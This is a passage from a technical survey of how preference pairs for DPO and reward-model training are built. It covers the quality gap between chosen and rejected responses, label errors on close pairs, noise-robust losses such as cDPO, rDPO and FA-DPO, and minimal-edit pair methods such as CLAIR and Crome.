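These results are a problem for both positions. Responses from a 32-billion-parameter model should be far better than those from a 1-billion or 0.6-billion-parameter model. So the chosen responses were good and the gap was wide, yet training achieved almost nothing. Curci and colleagues' explanation is that when the same two models write every pair, a model can guess the label from their habits of style. In support, they found that drawing responses from more models, still labelled by size and without a judge, recovered part of the loss for most of the models they trained.

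It is less clear why Geng and colleagues did not have the same problem. Both groups used OLMo 2 models, but Geng and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter version and their pairs came from Qwen 2.5 instead of Qwen3, and either difference could matter.

### How far the two positions agree

The two groups disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Geng and colleagues found that results stop improving once the gap is wide enough, and Pan and colleagues also expect little benefit from making the rejected response worse beyond some point. Both expect a model to learn almost nothing from pairs with no gap.

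They do disagree about whether a model can become much better than its chosen responses. Pan and colleagues consider this unreasonable to expect. They point to a special case of their formula for the best possible DPO model, in which $\beta$ is 1, the rejected responses come from the reference model, and the trained model imitates the chosen responses exactly. But they trained with $\beta$ at 0.1, where the formula no longer predicts exact imitation. Suppose 20% of the reference model's responses and 30% of the chosen responses cite a source. The best model then cites a source 30% of the time with $\beta$ at 1, and 98% of the time with $\beta$ at 0.1. The formula therefore supports the view of Geng and colleagues that a model can become much better than its chosen responses, as do their experiments.

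The two papers also disagree about whether chosen responses should be better than the model's own. The choice of benchmark explains some of this disagreement. Geng and colleagues saw little further benefit in an average over 11 benchmarks, while the 7 to 9 points reported by Pan and colleagues are on AlpacaEval 2 alone, which is much more sensitive to the choice of data. Across the four preference datasets that Geng and colleagues compared on Tülu, the average varied by 4 points and the AlpacaEval 2 score by 20. Some of that variation has little to do with quality or the gap. The 3-billion-parameter Llama and Qwen models score 18.7% and 17.8% on AlpacaEval 2, and their smaller partners score 8.8% and 7.2%. Yet Tülu scored 24.9% after training on the Llama pairs and 36.1% after training on the Qwen pairs.

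The rest of the disagreement may come from how good the chosen responses were compared with the trained model's own. When they are much better, the model can improve by imitating them, and the rejected response adds less. This was the case for Pan and colleagues, who raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 12.7% to 35.8% with SFT alone. When the chosen responses are no better than the model's own, SFT makes the model worse and it can learn only from the gap, as in the experiments by Geng and colleagues. The results of Xiao and colleagues fit this account. Their models wrote all the responses themselves, and making the rejected response worse while keeping the chosen one raised the win rate by about 20 points, compared with 2.9 points for Pan and colleagues.

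Results still conflict on pairs of a very good chosen response and a slightly less good rejected one. Such pairs made Tülu worse in the experiments by Geng and colleagues (72B over 32B), but improved it on all five benchmarks in those by Pan and colleagues (best over high). The difference may come from how the pairs were labeled. Pan and colleagues scored every response, so the chosen response in each pair was better, at least by the reward model's scores. With labels based on model size, the chosen response is better only on average, and when the average gap is small, many individual pairs are labeled the wrong way round.

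## Wrong labels among closely matched pairs

The closer two responses are in quality, the more often the label on the pair is wrong. The Bradley–Terry model gives the rate directly. If the better response leads by a reward gap of $\Delta$, an annotator who behaves as the model assumes picks the worse one with probability

$$P(\text{wrong label}) = 1 - \sigma(\Delta) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\Delta}}$$

The chance of a wrong label is 45% at a gap of 0.2, 12% at a gap of 2 and 2% at a gap of 4. If half the pairs in a collection had a gap of 0.2 and the other half a gap of 4, 23% of the labels would be wrong, and 96% of the errors would be in the close pairs. Asking more people helps much less with close pairs. A majority vote of three annotators is right 96% of the time at a gap of 2, but at a gap of 0.2 it takes about 270 annotators to reach 95%.

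The training loss already allows for errors of this kind. Minimising $-\log \sigma$ of the score difference means finding the rewards that make the observed labels most probable, and the calculation assumes that close pairs will often go the wrong way. With enough pairs, these errors average out. Other errors do not, such as those of an annotator who misreads the prompt or clicks the wrong button. If accidents like these flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels at random, the better response wins with probability

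$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)$$

and a reward model that ignores the accidents underestimates the gap. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a gap of 4 looks like 2.05, a gap of 2 looks like 1.42 and a gap of 0.2 looks like 0.16. The widest gap shrinks by about half and the narrowest by only a fifth. Purely random flips therefore distort wide pairs more than close ones, whose labels were little better than coin tosses to begin with.

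### What a close comparison can reveal

A label that is often wrong can still be informative. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of a response's features, $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, where $\phi$ lists the features and $w$ the weights. Fisher information measures how precisely data allow someone to estimate the weights. For one label on a pair whose features differ by $d$, it is

$$I = p(1-p)\, d\,d^\top$$

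where $p$ is the probability that the first response wins. With a single feature, this is $p(1-p)$ times the squared feature difference. The first factor is largest when $p$ is one half. For the same feature difference, a label at a gap of 0.2 carries 2.4 times as much information as one at a gap of 2, and 14 times as much as one at a gap of 4. When the outcome is almost certain in advance, observing it teaches very little.

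The second factor favours responses that differ a lot. In the calendar example, the full answer and the bare "38 days." are close in quality because one shows its working and the other is brief. A label on this pair is evidence about how much annotators value working compared with brevity. The clumsy version is also close in quality to the full answer, but their features are nearly the same, so a label on that pair provides almost no evidence. If the weights are 2 for working and 1 for brevity, a response that leads by 1 in working and trails by 1.8 in brevity has a gap of 0.2, and so does one that leads by 0.1 in working alone. Both labels are wrong 45% of the time, but the first carries about 400 times as much information in total. The argument for close pairs therefore supports pairs that are close in quality but differ in other ways.

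Training also needs wider pairs, because ties show how features trade off against each other but not which direction is better. With the same weights of 2 for working and 1 for brevity, a response that leads by 1 in working and trails by 2 in brevity is exactly tied with its partner. Labels on such ties would split evenly, which fits weights of (2, 1), but also (0, 0) and even (−2, −1), which would reverse every preference. If only one feature matters, the gap grows with the difference in that feature, and the most informative gap is about 2.4, where 8% of the labels are wrong.

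*Reviving The Classics* (Shen, Sun and Ton, 2025) used this theory to decide which pairs annotators should label. Its method, D-optimal selection, picks the batch of pairs with the largest determinant of the summed information matrix. The determinant is zero if any direction in feature space is missing, so a batch of exact ties would score zero. The features came from the last hidden layer of a small reward model, and $p$ came from that model's current predictions. A reward model that has not yet learned anything predicts one half for every pair, so at that stage the method selects only for differences between the responses. It begins to favor close calls as the predictions improve.

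They compared eight ways of choosing pairs, on two collections of prompts with responses from three language models. Two versions of D-optimal selection gave the most accurate and most stable reward models. They did better than choosing the pairs with the closest predicted scores or those with the widest gap. When the researchers also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts, choosing the closest scores improved the most. This fits the theory, because responses to different prompts can have similar scores but very different features. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) presents selection by Fisher information as more principled than earlier heuristics, and also credits it to Feng and colleagues (2025).

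### When the judge's errors are systematic

The information argument depends on errors being random and the reward having the assumed form, but a judge model's errors often follow a pattern. Suppose length and quality are unrelated, and a judge makes no random errors but adds 0.5 to the score of the longer response. At a gap of 2, the better response always wins, so the longer one wins half the time. At a gap of 0.2, the longer response always wins, so half the labels are wrong and length predicts every label. A model trained on these close pairs would learn only to write longer answers, and collecting more labels would reinforce this.

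Fisher information measures how quickly an estimate approaches the reward that produced the labels, including any bias in that reward. Selecting informative pairs could therefore make a model learn a judge's bias faster. The experiments by Shen and colleagues could not have revealed this problem. An existing reward model supplied the labels, and the same kind of model served as ground truth in the evaluation, so its mistakes counted as correct.

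Adding up scores can also produce systematic errors, even if the judge is right about every constraint. In a second example from *Reverse Preference Optimization for Complex Instruction Following*, one response satisfies constraints A, B and C and the other satisfies D, E and F. A filter based on total score would register no gap, although the responses differ on all six constraints. Whichever response a developer marks as chosen, the label is wrong about three of them.

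### Error rates in real preference data

Human annotators often disagree. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) cites 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its crowd workers, and about 73% among labellers at OpenAI. The disagreement rate overstates each annotator's error rate, since either person in a disagreement may be wrong. If two annotators are equally accurate and make independent errors, 63% agreement means each is right about 75% of the time, and 73% agreement means about 84%.

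To see how labeling errors depend on the gap, Wang and colleagues trained ten reward models on HH-RLHF, each on the pairs in a different order. They defined a pair's preference strength as the average margin across the ten models, so a negative strength means the models scored the rejected response higher on average. They had GPT-4 label a validation set and compared its labels with the original human labels in groups of 500 pairs.

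| Preference strength | Human label agrees with GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| Highest | 95.6% |
| Near zero | 54.4% |
| Lowest (negative) | 16.4% |

The first two rows look the way the Bradley–Terry formula predicts. In one pair with a strength of almost exactly zero, a user asks for help with an outdoor running routine, and the two responses are slightly different questions about what the user wants. Neither label for this pair seems right or wrong.

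The last row doesn't fit. In these pairs, the reward models scored the rejected response well above the chosen one, and GPT-4's labels usually matched. One example has a strength of −5.86, and if that were the true gap, annotators should get such a pair wrong about 0.3% of the time. Yet the strength was negative for about a quarter of the training pairs, though many of those were probably close to zero. So a collection can contain many wrong labels on pairs with large gaps, and a filter that removes only pairs with small gaps would miss them.

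Wang and colleagues also sorted the training data by strength and trained a new reward model on each tenth. Models trained on the two lowest tenths did worse than guessing on the validation set. Models trained on the next two, where strengths were around zero, were right about half the time. All the higher tenths helped, although the top one wasn't the best. The failure of the near-zero pairs is what we would expect from the example with exact ties, though it appears to contradict the information argument. A new reward model cannot learn which direction is better from close pairs alone. The experiment doesn't show whether close pairs would help a model that had already learned this from wider pairs.

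Newer collections have similar problems. In *When Data Is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) checked five open DPO datasets with the reward model FsfairX. In four of them, including UltraFeedback and TuluDPO (the Tülu 3 preference data), the reward model scored the chosen response higher in only 70–80% of pairs. That is no better than the 80.5% agreement with GPT-4 that Geng and colleagues got by labelling pairs by model size. Agreement was higher in the fifth, Code-Preference-Pairs, whose developers made the rejected responses by inserting bugs into working code, so the labels are right by construction.

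FsfairX makes mistakes too, so its 20–30% disagreement rate with the labels is not the labels' error rate. Its developers also trained it partly on UltraFeedback, and TuluDPO contains UltraFeedback data, so it is not fully independent of the labels it checked. However, Djuhera and colleagues did find arbitrary labels in UltraFeedback, on pairs in which both responses had the same score.

### Removing pairs and flipping labels

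The simplest remedy is to drop the close pairs. Djuhera and colleagues compared this with dropping only the pairs whose labels contradicted the reward model's scores, using HelpSteer3, a human-labeled dataset. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the dataset and evaluated the models on two leaderboards of six benchmarks each.

| Pairs kept | Llama, board 1 | Llama, board 2 | Qwen, board 1 | Qwen, board 2 |
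|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.5 | 39.2 | 65.7 | 47.4 |
| Widest 40% of gaps | 63.2 | 37.7 | 65.4 | 46.6 |
| Those whose label the reward model confirms | 64.0 | 39.6 | 66.0 | 47.7 |

Keeping only the pairs with wide gaps lowered all four scores, and removing contradicted pairs raised all four. Most of the differences are under a point, so their consistent direction is more convincing than their size. If the researchers calculated the gap as chosen minus rejected, the widest 40% are almost certainly a subset of the confirmed pairs, and the comparison shows that close pairs with confirmed labels were worth keeping. But the wide-gap filter also left much less training data, which could explain some of the drop in scores.

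If the close pairs were labelled correctly, dropping them would remove everything a model could learn from them about trade-offs between qualities. This loss may be small for general chat, where Xiao and colleagues found that narrow pairs helped, but much less than wide ones. Dropping pairs where the reward model contradicts the annotator removes evidence of the reward model's mistakes whenever the annotator is right.

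Flipping a label keeps the pair in the training data, but it helps only if the label is more likely wrong than right. That seems to hold for the lowest-strength pairs, where GPT-4's labels differed from the human ones 84% of the time. Near a strength of zero, the flipped label would be about as likely to be wrong as the original. Wang and colleagues flipped the labels of the lowest fifth of their training data, and reward models trained on these pairs improved. *RLTHF* (2025) applies the same idea to DPO. The researchers trained a reward model on all the human labels and flipped those that conflicted with its scores, 25% in HH-RLHF and 20% in TL;DR, a collection of summaries. DPO improved the model more with the flipped labels than with the originals. *RLTHF* also notes that wrongly labelled pairs are hard to separate from hard-to-label ones by reward score, because their scores overlap.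 Flipping a close pair that was labelled correctly does more harm than dropping it, since it trains the model to prefer the worse response.

### Losses that allow for wrong labels

Other remedies keep every pair and label and change the loss. Write $m = s(y_w) - s(y_l)$ for the implicit-reward margin. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Mitchell proposed in 2023, applies label smoothing, a standard technique that treats each label as right with probability $1 - \varepsilon$:

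$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}} = -(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) - \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)$$

Robust DPO (rDPO), from Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), subtracts the reversed-label term instead of adding it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{-(1-\varepsilon)\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\log\sigma(-m)}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

The subtraction cancels the effect of random flips on average. If accidents flip a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels, the expected value of this loss equals the ordinary DPO loss on the unflipped labels. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, compare the two methods by their gradient weights. Ordinary DPO gives a pair the weight $\sigma(-m)$. cDPO subtracts $\varepsilon$ from this weight, and rDPO adds $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the weights are:

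| Margin $m$ | DPO | cDPO | rDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 1.01 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| 2.2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.14 |

cDPO stops widening a pair at a margin of 2.2 and pulls it back if it goes further. rDPO never stops.

The full calendar answer and "38 days." are a close pair. If the true gap between them is 0.2, annotators prefer the full answer 55% of the time. Accidentally flipping 10% of the labels lowers this to 54%. If the model saw many labels on this comparison, DPO would settle at a margin of 0.16 and cDPO at 0.13, while rDPO would recover the true 0.20. cDPO moves the estimate further towards zero because it lowers confidence to allow for label errors but doesn't undo the errors already in the data.

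Preference datasets usually have only one label per pair, which changes how cDPO and rDPO compare. If that label is wrong, cDPO limits the error by stopping at a margin of 2.2 in the wrong direction. rDPO pushes in the wrong direction harder than plain DPO does, with a starting weight of 0.63 against 0.50. It relies on correctly labelled pairs with similar features to cancel the mistake, but only slightly more than half of close pairs are labelled correctly.

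Setting $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 when no labels were wrong by accident would hurt both methods. cDPO would train every pair a little less and stop at a margin of 2.2, though this cap hardly matters for pairs that are close in wording, because they rarely reach it. rDPO would overcorrect. With labels that favour the full answer 55% of the time, it would settle at a margin of 0.25 instead of 0.20. At a true gap of 4, where 98% of labels agree, its margin would keep growing, because the labels are more consistent than an error rate of 10% allows.

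Both losses use the same error rate for every pair, although errors in practice depend on the pair. Xu and colleagues therefore estimate a separate rate $\varepsilon_i$ for each one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{FA-DPO}} = -\log\big[(1-\varepsilon_i)\,\sigma(m) + \varepsilon_i\,\sigma(-m)\big]$$

A logistic regression predicts each pair's label error rate, $\varepsilon_i$, from the lengths of the two responses, their probabilities under the model, and their implicit rewards. Training alternates between this regression and the language model. At a margin of zero, a pair with an estimated error rate of 10% has a weight of 0.40, and one with a rate of 45% has a weight of 0.05. At 50% the weight is zero, and above that the method trains on the reversed label. A correctly labelled close pair would lose nine tenths of its usual starting weight if the regression estimated its error rate at 45%.

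The regression cannot easily distinguish accidents from close calls. A gap of 0.2 with no accidents produces a 55% majority, and so does a gap of 4 when accidents flip 45% of the labels. The paper proves that the estimated error rates converge to the right values, but only if the language model already predicts the true preferences correctly.

### How much the corrected losses help

According to Xu and colleagues, Gao, Alon and Metzler reported in 2024 that 10% more flipped labels can lower the win rate by 30%. Xu and colleagues ran their own test with Pythia-1B, a small, older model, on UltraFeedback and HH_Golden, a version of Anthropic's data with a wider gap between the responses. They flipped the labels of pairs that a randomly initialised formula marked as error-prone based on features such as length. Their results are win rates against the model before preference training, with DeepSeek-V3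 as the judge.

| Loss | UltraFeedback, none flipped | 10% | 40% | HH_Golden, none flipped | 10% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 67.0% | 60.1% | 64.4% | 87.0% | 34.1% | 26.9% |
| cDPO | 66.7% | 67.8% | 67.1% | 88.4% | 57.0% | 49.1% |
| rDPO | 65.6% | 56.7% | 57.8% | 77.3% | 82.8% | 54.1% |
| FA-DPO | 66.9% | 68.5% | 69.8% | 88.7% | 88.9% | 78.6% |

Flipping 10% of the labels lowered plain DPO's score by 53 points on HH_Golden but by only 7 on UltraFeedback. Wrong labels did far more harm where the gap was wide, as the calculation with random accidents suggested. A flipped label on a wide pair trains the model to prefer a response that is clearly bad and, in HH_Golden, easy to recognise. Neither cDPO nor rDPO was reliably better than the other, and on UltraFeedback rDPO did worse than plain DPO at both flip rates in the table.

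FA-DPO's lead is less impressive than it looks, because the method predicts errors from length and the simulated errors depended partly on length. The experiment also provides little evidence about close pairs, because the researchers removed every pair whose scores differed by 0.5 or less, about 30% of the training data, before flipping labels in UltraFeedback.

The UltraFeedback column with no flipped labels is more useful here, because that run's data included the close pairs and any errors already in the labels. None of the corrected losses had a higher judged win rate than plain DPO, although FA-DPO ranked more held-out pairs correctly (73.1% against 68.2%).

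Label smoothing may be more useful for pairs with a strong preference than for closely matched ones. When Wang and colleagues trained reward models on the tenth of their data with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. Smoothing kept the training loss above zero and improved the models considerably. This makes sense because smoothing has most of its effect once a margin is large, and easy pairs reach large margins first.

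### Margin terms

The last remedy asks for a bigger lead in the pairs with a bigger gap. In DPO, the resulting loss, often called DPO with an offset, is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(m - \delta)$$

where $\delta$ grows with the quality gap. The gradient weight becomes $\sigma(\delta - m)$. At the start of training, a pair with $\delta = 0.2$ has a weight of 0.55 and one with $\delta = 2$ has a weight of 0.88. The close pair keeps roughly its usual weight but counts for less relative to the others. If its label is correct, little is lost. If its label is wrong, the margin term does nothing to protect the model, apart from the wide pairs' greater influence.

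Wang and colleagues added such a term to their reward-model loss and used the preference strength as $\delta$. Their printed formula puts the strength outside the logarithm, where it would be a constant with no effect on training, so they presumably meant to put it inside. They report better reward models when they apply the margin to all the data. But with the margin alone, accuracy on the original validation set peaked after about 4,500 steps and then fell, and accuracy on the pairs that GPT-4 had relabelled fluctuated. Versions that also flipped or smoothed suspect labels were steadier, and so was reinforcement learning with those reward models.

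*Reverse Preference Optimization* sets $\delta$ to 0.05 times the number of constraints on which the two responses differ. On an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the full method beat DPO by 4.6 points on SysBench and 2.5 on Multi-IF. The margin term probably contributed little to this improvement, because the starting weight only rises from 0.51 for a pair that differs on one constraint to 0.57 for one that differs on six. The improvement more likely came from reversing constraints in the prompt, which removes the systematic errors that come from comparing total scores.

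## Pairs made by minimal edits

Two sampled responses usually differ in many ways besides quality, which causes the credit assignment problem. Developers can reduce it by writing one response as an edit of the other. The pair can then be close in wording even when the quality gap is large, as in the calendar answers that end in 38 and 48.

The reward formula from the discussion of Fisher information, $r(x,y) = w^\top \phi(x,y)$, shows why this helps. One training step on a pair changes the weights in proportion to

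$$\sigma(r_l - r_w)\,(\phi_w - \phi_l)$$

where $r_w$, $r_l$, $\phi_w$ and $\phi_l$ are the rewards and features of the chosen and rejected responses. If a feature has the same value in both responses, its weight doesn't change. Suppose the features are correctness (0 or 1) and length in hundreds of words. A correct answer of 300 words and a wrong one of 200 words differ by (1, 1), so training raises the weight on length as much as the weight on correctness. If an editor instead makes the wrong answer by changing one figure in the correct one, the difference is (1, 0) and only the weight on correctness rises.

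A single edited pair isn't enough to identify the flaw. If the chosen answer gives a total of 38 and the rejected one gives 48, a model could learn to prefer smaller totals. Only a collection of pairs with different numbers rules that out. Edited pairs also don't correct an existing bias. If the model already favours long answers, pairs of equal length don't change that preference.

*Di3PO* (2026) also applies this argument to image generators, which can have trouble drawing legible lettering. Two images from different random seeds differ in background and lighting as well as in the letters, so the method makes pairs that are nearly identical outside the lettering.

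### How developers make the edits

In one procedure, developers sample a response from the model they are training, and a person or a stronger model revises it. The revision becomes the chosen response and the original the rejected one. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues mention two earlier uses of revision. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues (2022) gave a language model written criteria and prompted it to revise answers to be safer. The Llama 3.1 developers had people revise responses, though apparently to widen the quality gap rather than to keep the two texts close.

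The opposite procedure starts with a good answer and damages it in one respect, for example by changing a figure or dropping a step. The Code-Preference-Pairs dataset, which contains inserted bugs, is an example. This is easier for the editor, since breaking a correct proof takes less skill than repairing a wrong one. The preference label is also fairly reliable, as long as the original answer was good and the edit made it worse.

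A developer can also make a pair without editing, by letting two responses share a beginning and then diverge. The shared beginning can be part of a response, as in the tree search by Kim and colleagues, or part of a conversation.

Edits can leave traces of the editor. If GPT-4 revises every chosen response, its phrasing habits appear only in the chosen responses, and the model being trained can lower its loss by imitating them. If an editor damages every rejected response, the model may learn to recognise the damage by its style. Using both procedures on one dataset reduces the problem, because edited text then appears among both chosen and rejected responses.

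### Branching from a shared conversation

*PLAYPEN* (Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues, 2025) compared pairs that branch at a single turn with pairs of whole conversations. The models played word games such as Taboo, in which one player describes a word without using forbidden words and the other guesses it. A program runs the game and scores the result, so no judge model is needed.

One study first trained Llama-3.1 models with SFT on successful games, then applied DPO in two ways. The dialogue version pairs a successful game with an aborted or lost one that began from the same instructions. The turn version pairs one turn from a successful game with a different response to the same conversation so far.

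The score is the share of games the model finished within the rules, multiplied by the average quality of its play in those games. The table shows this score for new rounds of the training games and for games the model had not trained on.

| Llama-3.1 model | 8B, trained games | 8B, new games | 70B, trained games | 70B, new games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 19.4 | 24.6 | 37.2 | 47.4 |
| After SFT | 40.1 | 22.5 | 53.6 | 54.4 |
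| SFT, then DPO on dialogues | 32.3 | 19.5 | 36.9 | 45.5 |
| SFT, then DPO on turns | 33.3 | 21.0 | 38.7 | 50.7 |

Turn pairs did better than dialogue pairs in all four columns, but training on either made the model worse than SFT alone. Horst and colleagues suspect that likelihood displacement is the cause. The comparison between the two kinds of pairs is uneven because there were about 87,600 turn pairs and only 10,100 dialogue pairs.

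Training on turns leads on the trained games only because the models follow the rules more often. The 70B model finished 68% of these games within the rules after training on turns and 52% after training on dialogues, but its quality of play was lower after training on turns (57 against 70). The 8B model showed the same pattern. A turn pair can isolate a fault in a single turn, such as a forbidden word, but poor strategy may be spread over several turns, and a turn pair can even mislabel it. Horst and colleagues assume that every turn in a successful game was good, though they acknowledge that players sometimes win after a bad clue.

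### Damaging and improving answers for a reward model

In *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025) train reward models on answers edited to be better or worse. Their method, Crome, starts from UltraFeedback. For each question, Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the attributes that should determine quality, such as factuality or relevance. It then rewrites an answer to improve or worsen one attribute while changing as little else as possible. Crome labels an improved answer as better than the original, and the original as better than a worsened one.

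They also add pairs labelled as ties. To make one, they take two answers and attach them to an unrelated question. Neither answer is any use there, so the reward model should score them equally, whatever their length or style. For these pairs the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tie}} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2. (The printed formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward large differences.) Finally, they keep only the added pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

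The comparison below uses reward models built on Gemma-2-9B-IT. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses, and reWordBench repeats such tests after changes that should not affect the result, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant code. RRM is an earlier method that adds pairs made with responses to other prompts. A pairwise model takes both responses as input together, while a Bradley–Terry model scores each one separately.

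| Training data | RewardBench, pairwise | RewardBench, Bradley–Terry | reWordBench, pairwise | reWordBench, Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 81.2% | 79.1% | 60.0% | 61.5% |
| With RRM's pairs | 82.5% | 83.5% | 64.7% | 65.7% |
| With Crome's edits and ties | 87.8% | 85.5% | 72.7% | 69.8% |

On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, Crome was slightly less accurate than the ordinary reward model (74.0% against 74.6% in the pairwise version). The ordinary model may get some of its accuracy from stylistic features that happen to predict the labels in that dataset, which would explain the difference. Most of Crome's gain over RRM on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning. On difficult chat questions, it gained 1.3 points in the pairwise version and lost 3.3 in the other.

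Srivastava and colleagues' ablation is more relevant to minimal edits than their main result. It compared several kinds of tie with no ties, and the version with edits alone performed worst. This agrees with the gradient argument, since edited pairs teach a reward model what matters but don't remove its reliance on length or formatting. The original UltraFeedback pairs, which were still in the training data, would keep reinforcing that reliance. However, a tie under an irrelevant question only trains the model to ignore style when both answers are useless, so the model has to generalise from that to ignore style between two relevant answers.

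Srivastava and colleagues' theoretical analysis implies that the number of irrelevant features should matter little. The error depends on the logarithm of that number, so going from 100 irrelevant features to 10,000 would require only about twice as many edited pairs. But the proof assumes perfect edits, in which changing the relevant feature never changes the irrelevant ones. Real edits often break this assumption. For example, adding a missing step to a calculation also makes it longer. Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that edits by a language model do not isolate attributes perfectly.

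Some of the improvement may also come from Gemini's edits passing its knowledge on to a weaker reward model. When the smaller Gemma-3-27B-IT made the edits, the pairwise RewardBench score was 85.2%, lower than with Gemini but still above RRM's. The experiments don't include training a language model on the pairs. The closest test uses the reward model to select the best of several responses. With 32 responses per prompt, GPT-4 preferred Crome's selection in 45% of cases and the ordinary reward model's in 22%, with ties in the rest.

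### Revising a model's own answers

The main experiment on language models is by D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, who call their procedure Contrastive Learning from AI Revisions (CLAIR). They sampled answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and asked GPT-4 Turbo to act as a teacher who minimally improves a student's work. They told it to make each answer clearer, more correct and more engaging, and to copy every part that needed no correction. They discarded revisions that changed the length too much.

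They made three other datasets from the same 32,000 UltraFeedback prompts. The first pairs two answers from Llama, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. The second uses UltraFeedback's existing responses from other models. The third pairs Llama's answer with a new one written by GPT-4 Turbo, and always treats GPT-4 Turbo's answer as the better one. This third dataset is the control for revision, because its chosen answers also come from GPT-4 Turbo but are not revisions of Llama's.

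The main measure was MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers. GPT-3.5 Turbo checks whether each response matches the known answer. The June 2024 and August 2024 versions have different questions, and Llama scored 41.5% and 40.5% on them before training. Each run lasted 18 passes through the data, and the table gives the change in score, in percentage points, at the best of the 18 checkpoints.

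| Chosen and rejected | DPO, June | DPO, August | APO-zero, June | APO-zero, August | SFT, June | SFT, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo's revision over Llama's answer | +0.55 | +5.05 | +7.65 | +5.95 | +0.65 | +2.70 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's fresh answer over Llama's answer | −5.00 | −3.10 | −1.70 | −4.85 | +2.45 | +5.05 |
| Better over worse of two Llama answers | +4.00 | +5.20 | +4.65 | +5.35 | +0.65 | +4.20 |
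| Better over worse answer from other models | +1.10 | +4.30 | +0.80 | +4.65 | −1.95 | +2.85 |

The 7.65-point gain came from training on revisions with APO-zero, the loss that raises the chosen response's probability and lowers the rejected one's. The gain closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4 Turbo. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues conclude that the close contrast in the revised pairs contributes greatly to performance.

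Training on GPT-4 Turbo's minimal revisions of Llama's answers worked better than training on its fresh answers, by 5.6 points on the June questions and 8.2 on the August ones under DPO, and by more than 9 on both under APO-zero. The quality of the chosen responses can't explain this advantage, because the fresh answers worked better than the revisions under SFT, which uses only the chosen responses. The fresh answers did harm only when training contrasted them with Llama's answers.

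The revisions compare much less favourably with judged pairs of Llama's own answers. Under plain DPO, the revisions added 0.55 points in June, while the judged pairs added 4.00. In August the two were almost equal. The revisions did better only with APO-zero, which suits them because the chosen text is better than what Llama writes and Llama is unlikely to produce it. The 7.65 points therefore come from both the dataset and a loss chosen to match it.

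Even with the best loss for each dataset, the revisions' lead over judged Llama answers shrank from 3.0 points on the June set to 0.6 on the August set. The June set has 988 questions, so one score near 45% has a standard error of about 1.6 points, and choosing the best of 18 checkpoints on the test itself adds uncertainty. On the average over all checkpoints, a steadier measure, the revisions led by 1.3 points on both sets, again with the best loss for each dataset.

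That advantage is small, and the baseline was weak because the judge compared only two samples per prompt. Taking the best and worst of five would have widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses. On AlpacaEval 2, the judged Llama pairs gained 7.6 points with their best loss function, compared with 5.1 for the revisions. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues give more weight to MixEval-Hard because its questions have known answers.

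Scores on individual subjects also moved in different directions. With its best loss, the model trained on revisions rose from 34.3% to 49.2% on the trivia questions, which account for 1.8 points of its 3.0-point lead in June. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, it fell from 43.7% to 39.0%. All four datasets lowered the MMLU score, and the judged Llama pairs lowered it the least.

The training curves could not be used to predict which dataset would work. Implicit rewards on held-out pairs changed in much the same way with GPT-4 Turbo's revisions as with its fresh answers, although one dataset improved the model and the other damaged it. A growing margin between chosen and rejected responses shows that the model has learned to tell them apart, but not which feature it uses to do so.

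### How minimal the revisions were

The revisions overlapped with the originals only slightly more than two independent Llama answers did with each other, with an average Jaccard overlap of 43% compared with 39%. If both texts have 100 distinct words, that means about 60 shared words instead of 56. The edit distance was only 12% smaller, at 1,108 characters compared with 1,258. Answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from scratch overlapped less with the originals, at 24%.

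In one example from the paper, the prompt contains a table of restaurants, and Llama's answer says that two of the five are in Paris. GPT-4 Turbo's revision corrects the number to three, but it also adds a percentage, drops a closing question to the user and expands the last paragraph with a remark about Paris as a culinary capital. The label therefore rewards the embellishment as well as the correction, as expected given the request for a more engaging answer.

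The experiment shows that a strong model's text is much more useful in contrastive training when it follows the outline of an answer from the model being trained, but it doesn't test minimal edits as the gradient argument describes them. A stricter test would give the editor one fault to correct and reject any revision that changed anything else.

Other researchers avoid very close pairs. *Modeling Attributional Style at Scale* (2026) drops pairs whose judge scores differ by less than 0.5 or whose ROUGE-L score is above 0.95. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. The calendar answers with 38 and 48 share 18 of their 19 words and score 0.947, so they would narrowly pass the filter. Two longer solutions that differ only by one wrong digit would be dropped, although the argument for minimal edits recommends such pairs. The filter makes sense for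 sampled responses, where near-duplicates seldom differ meaningfully in quality.

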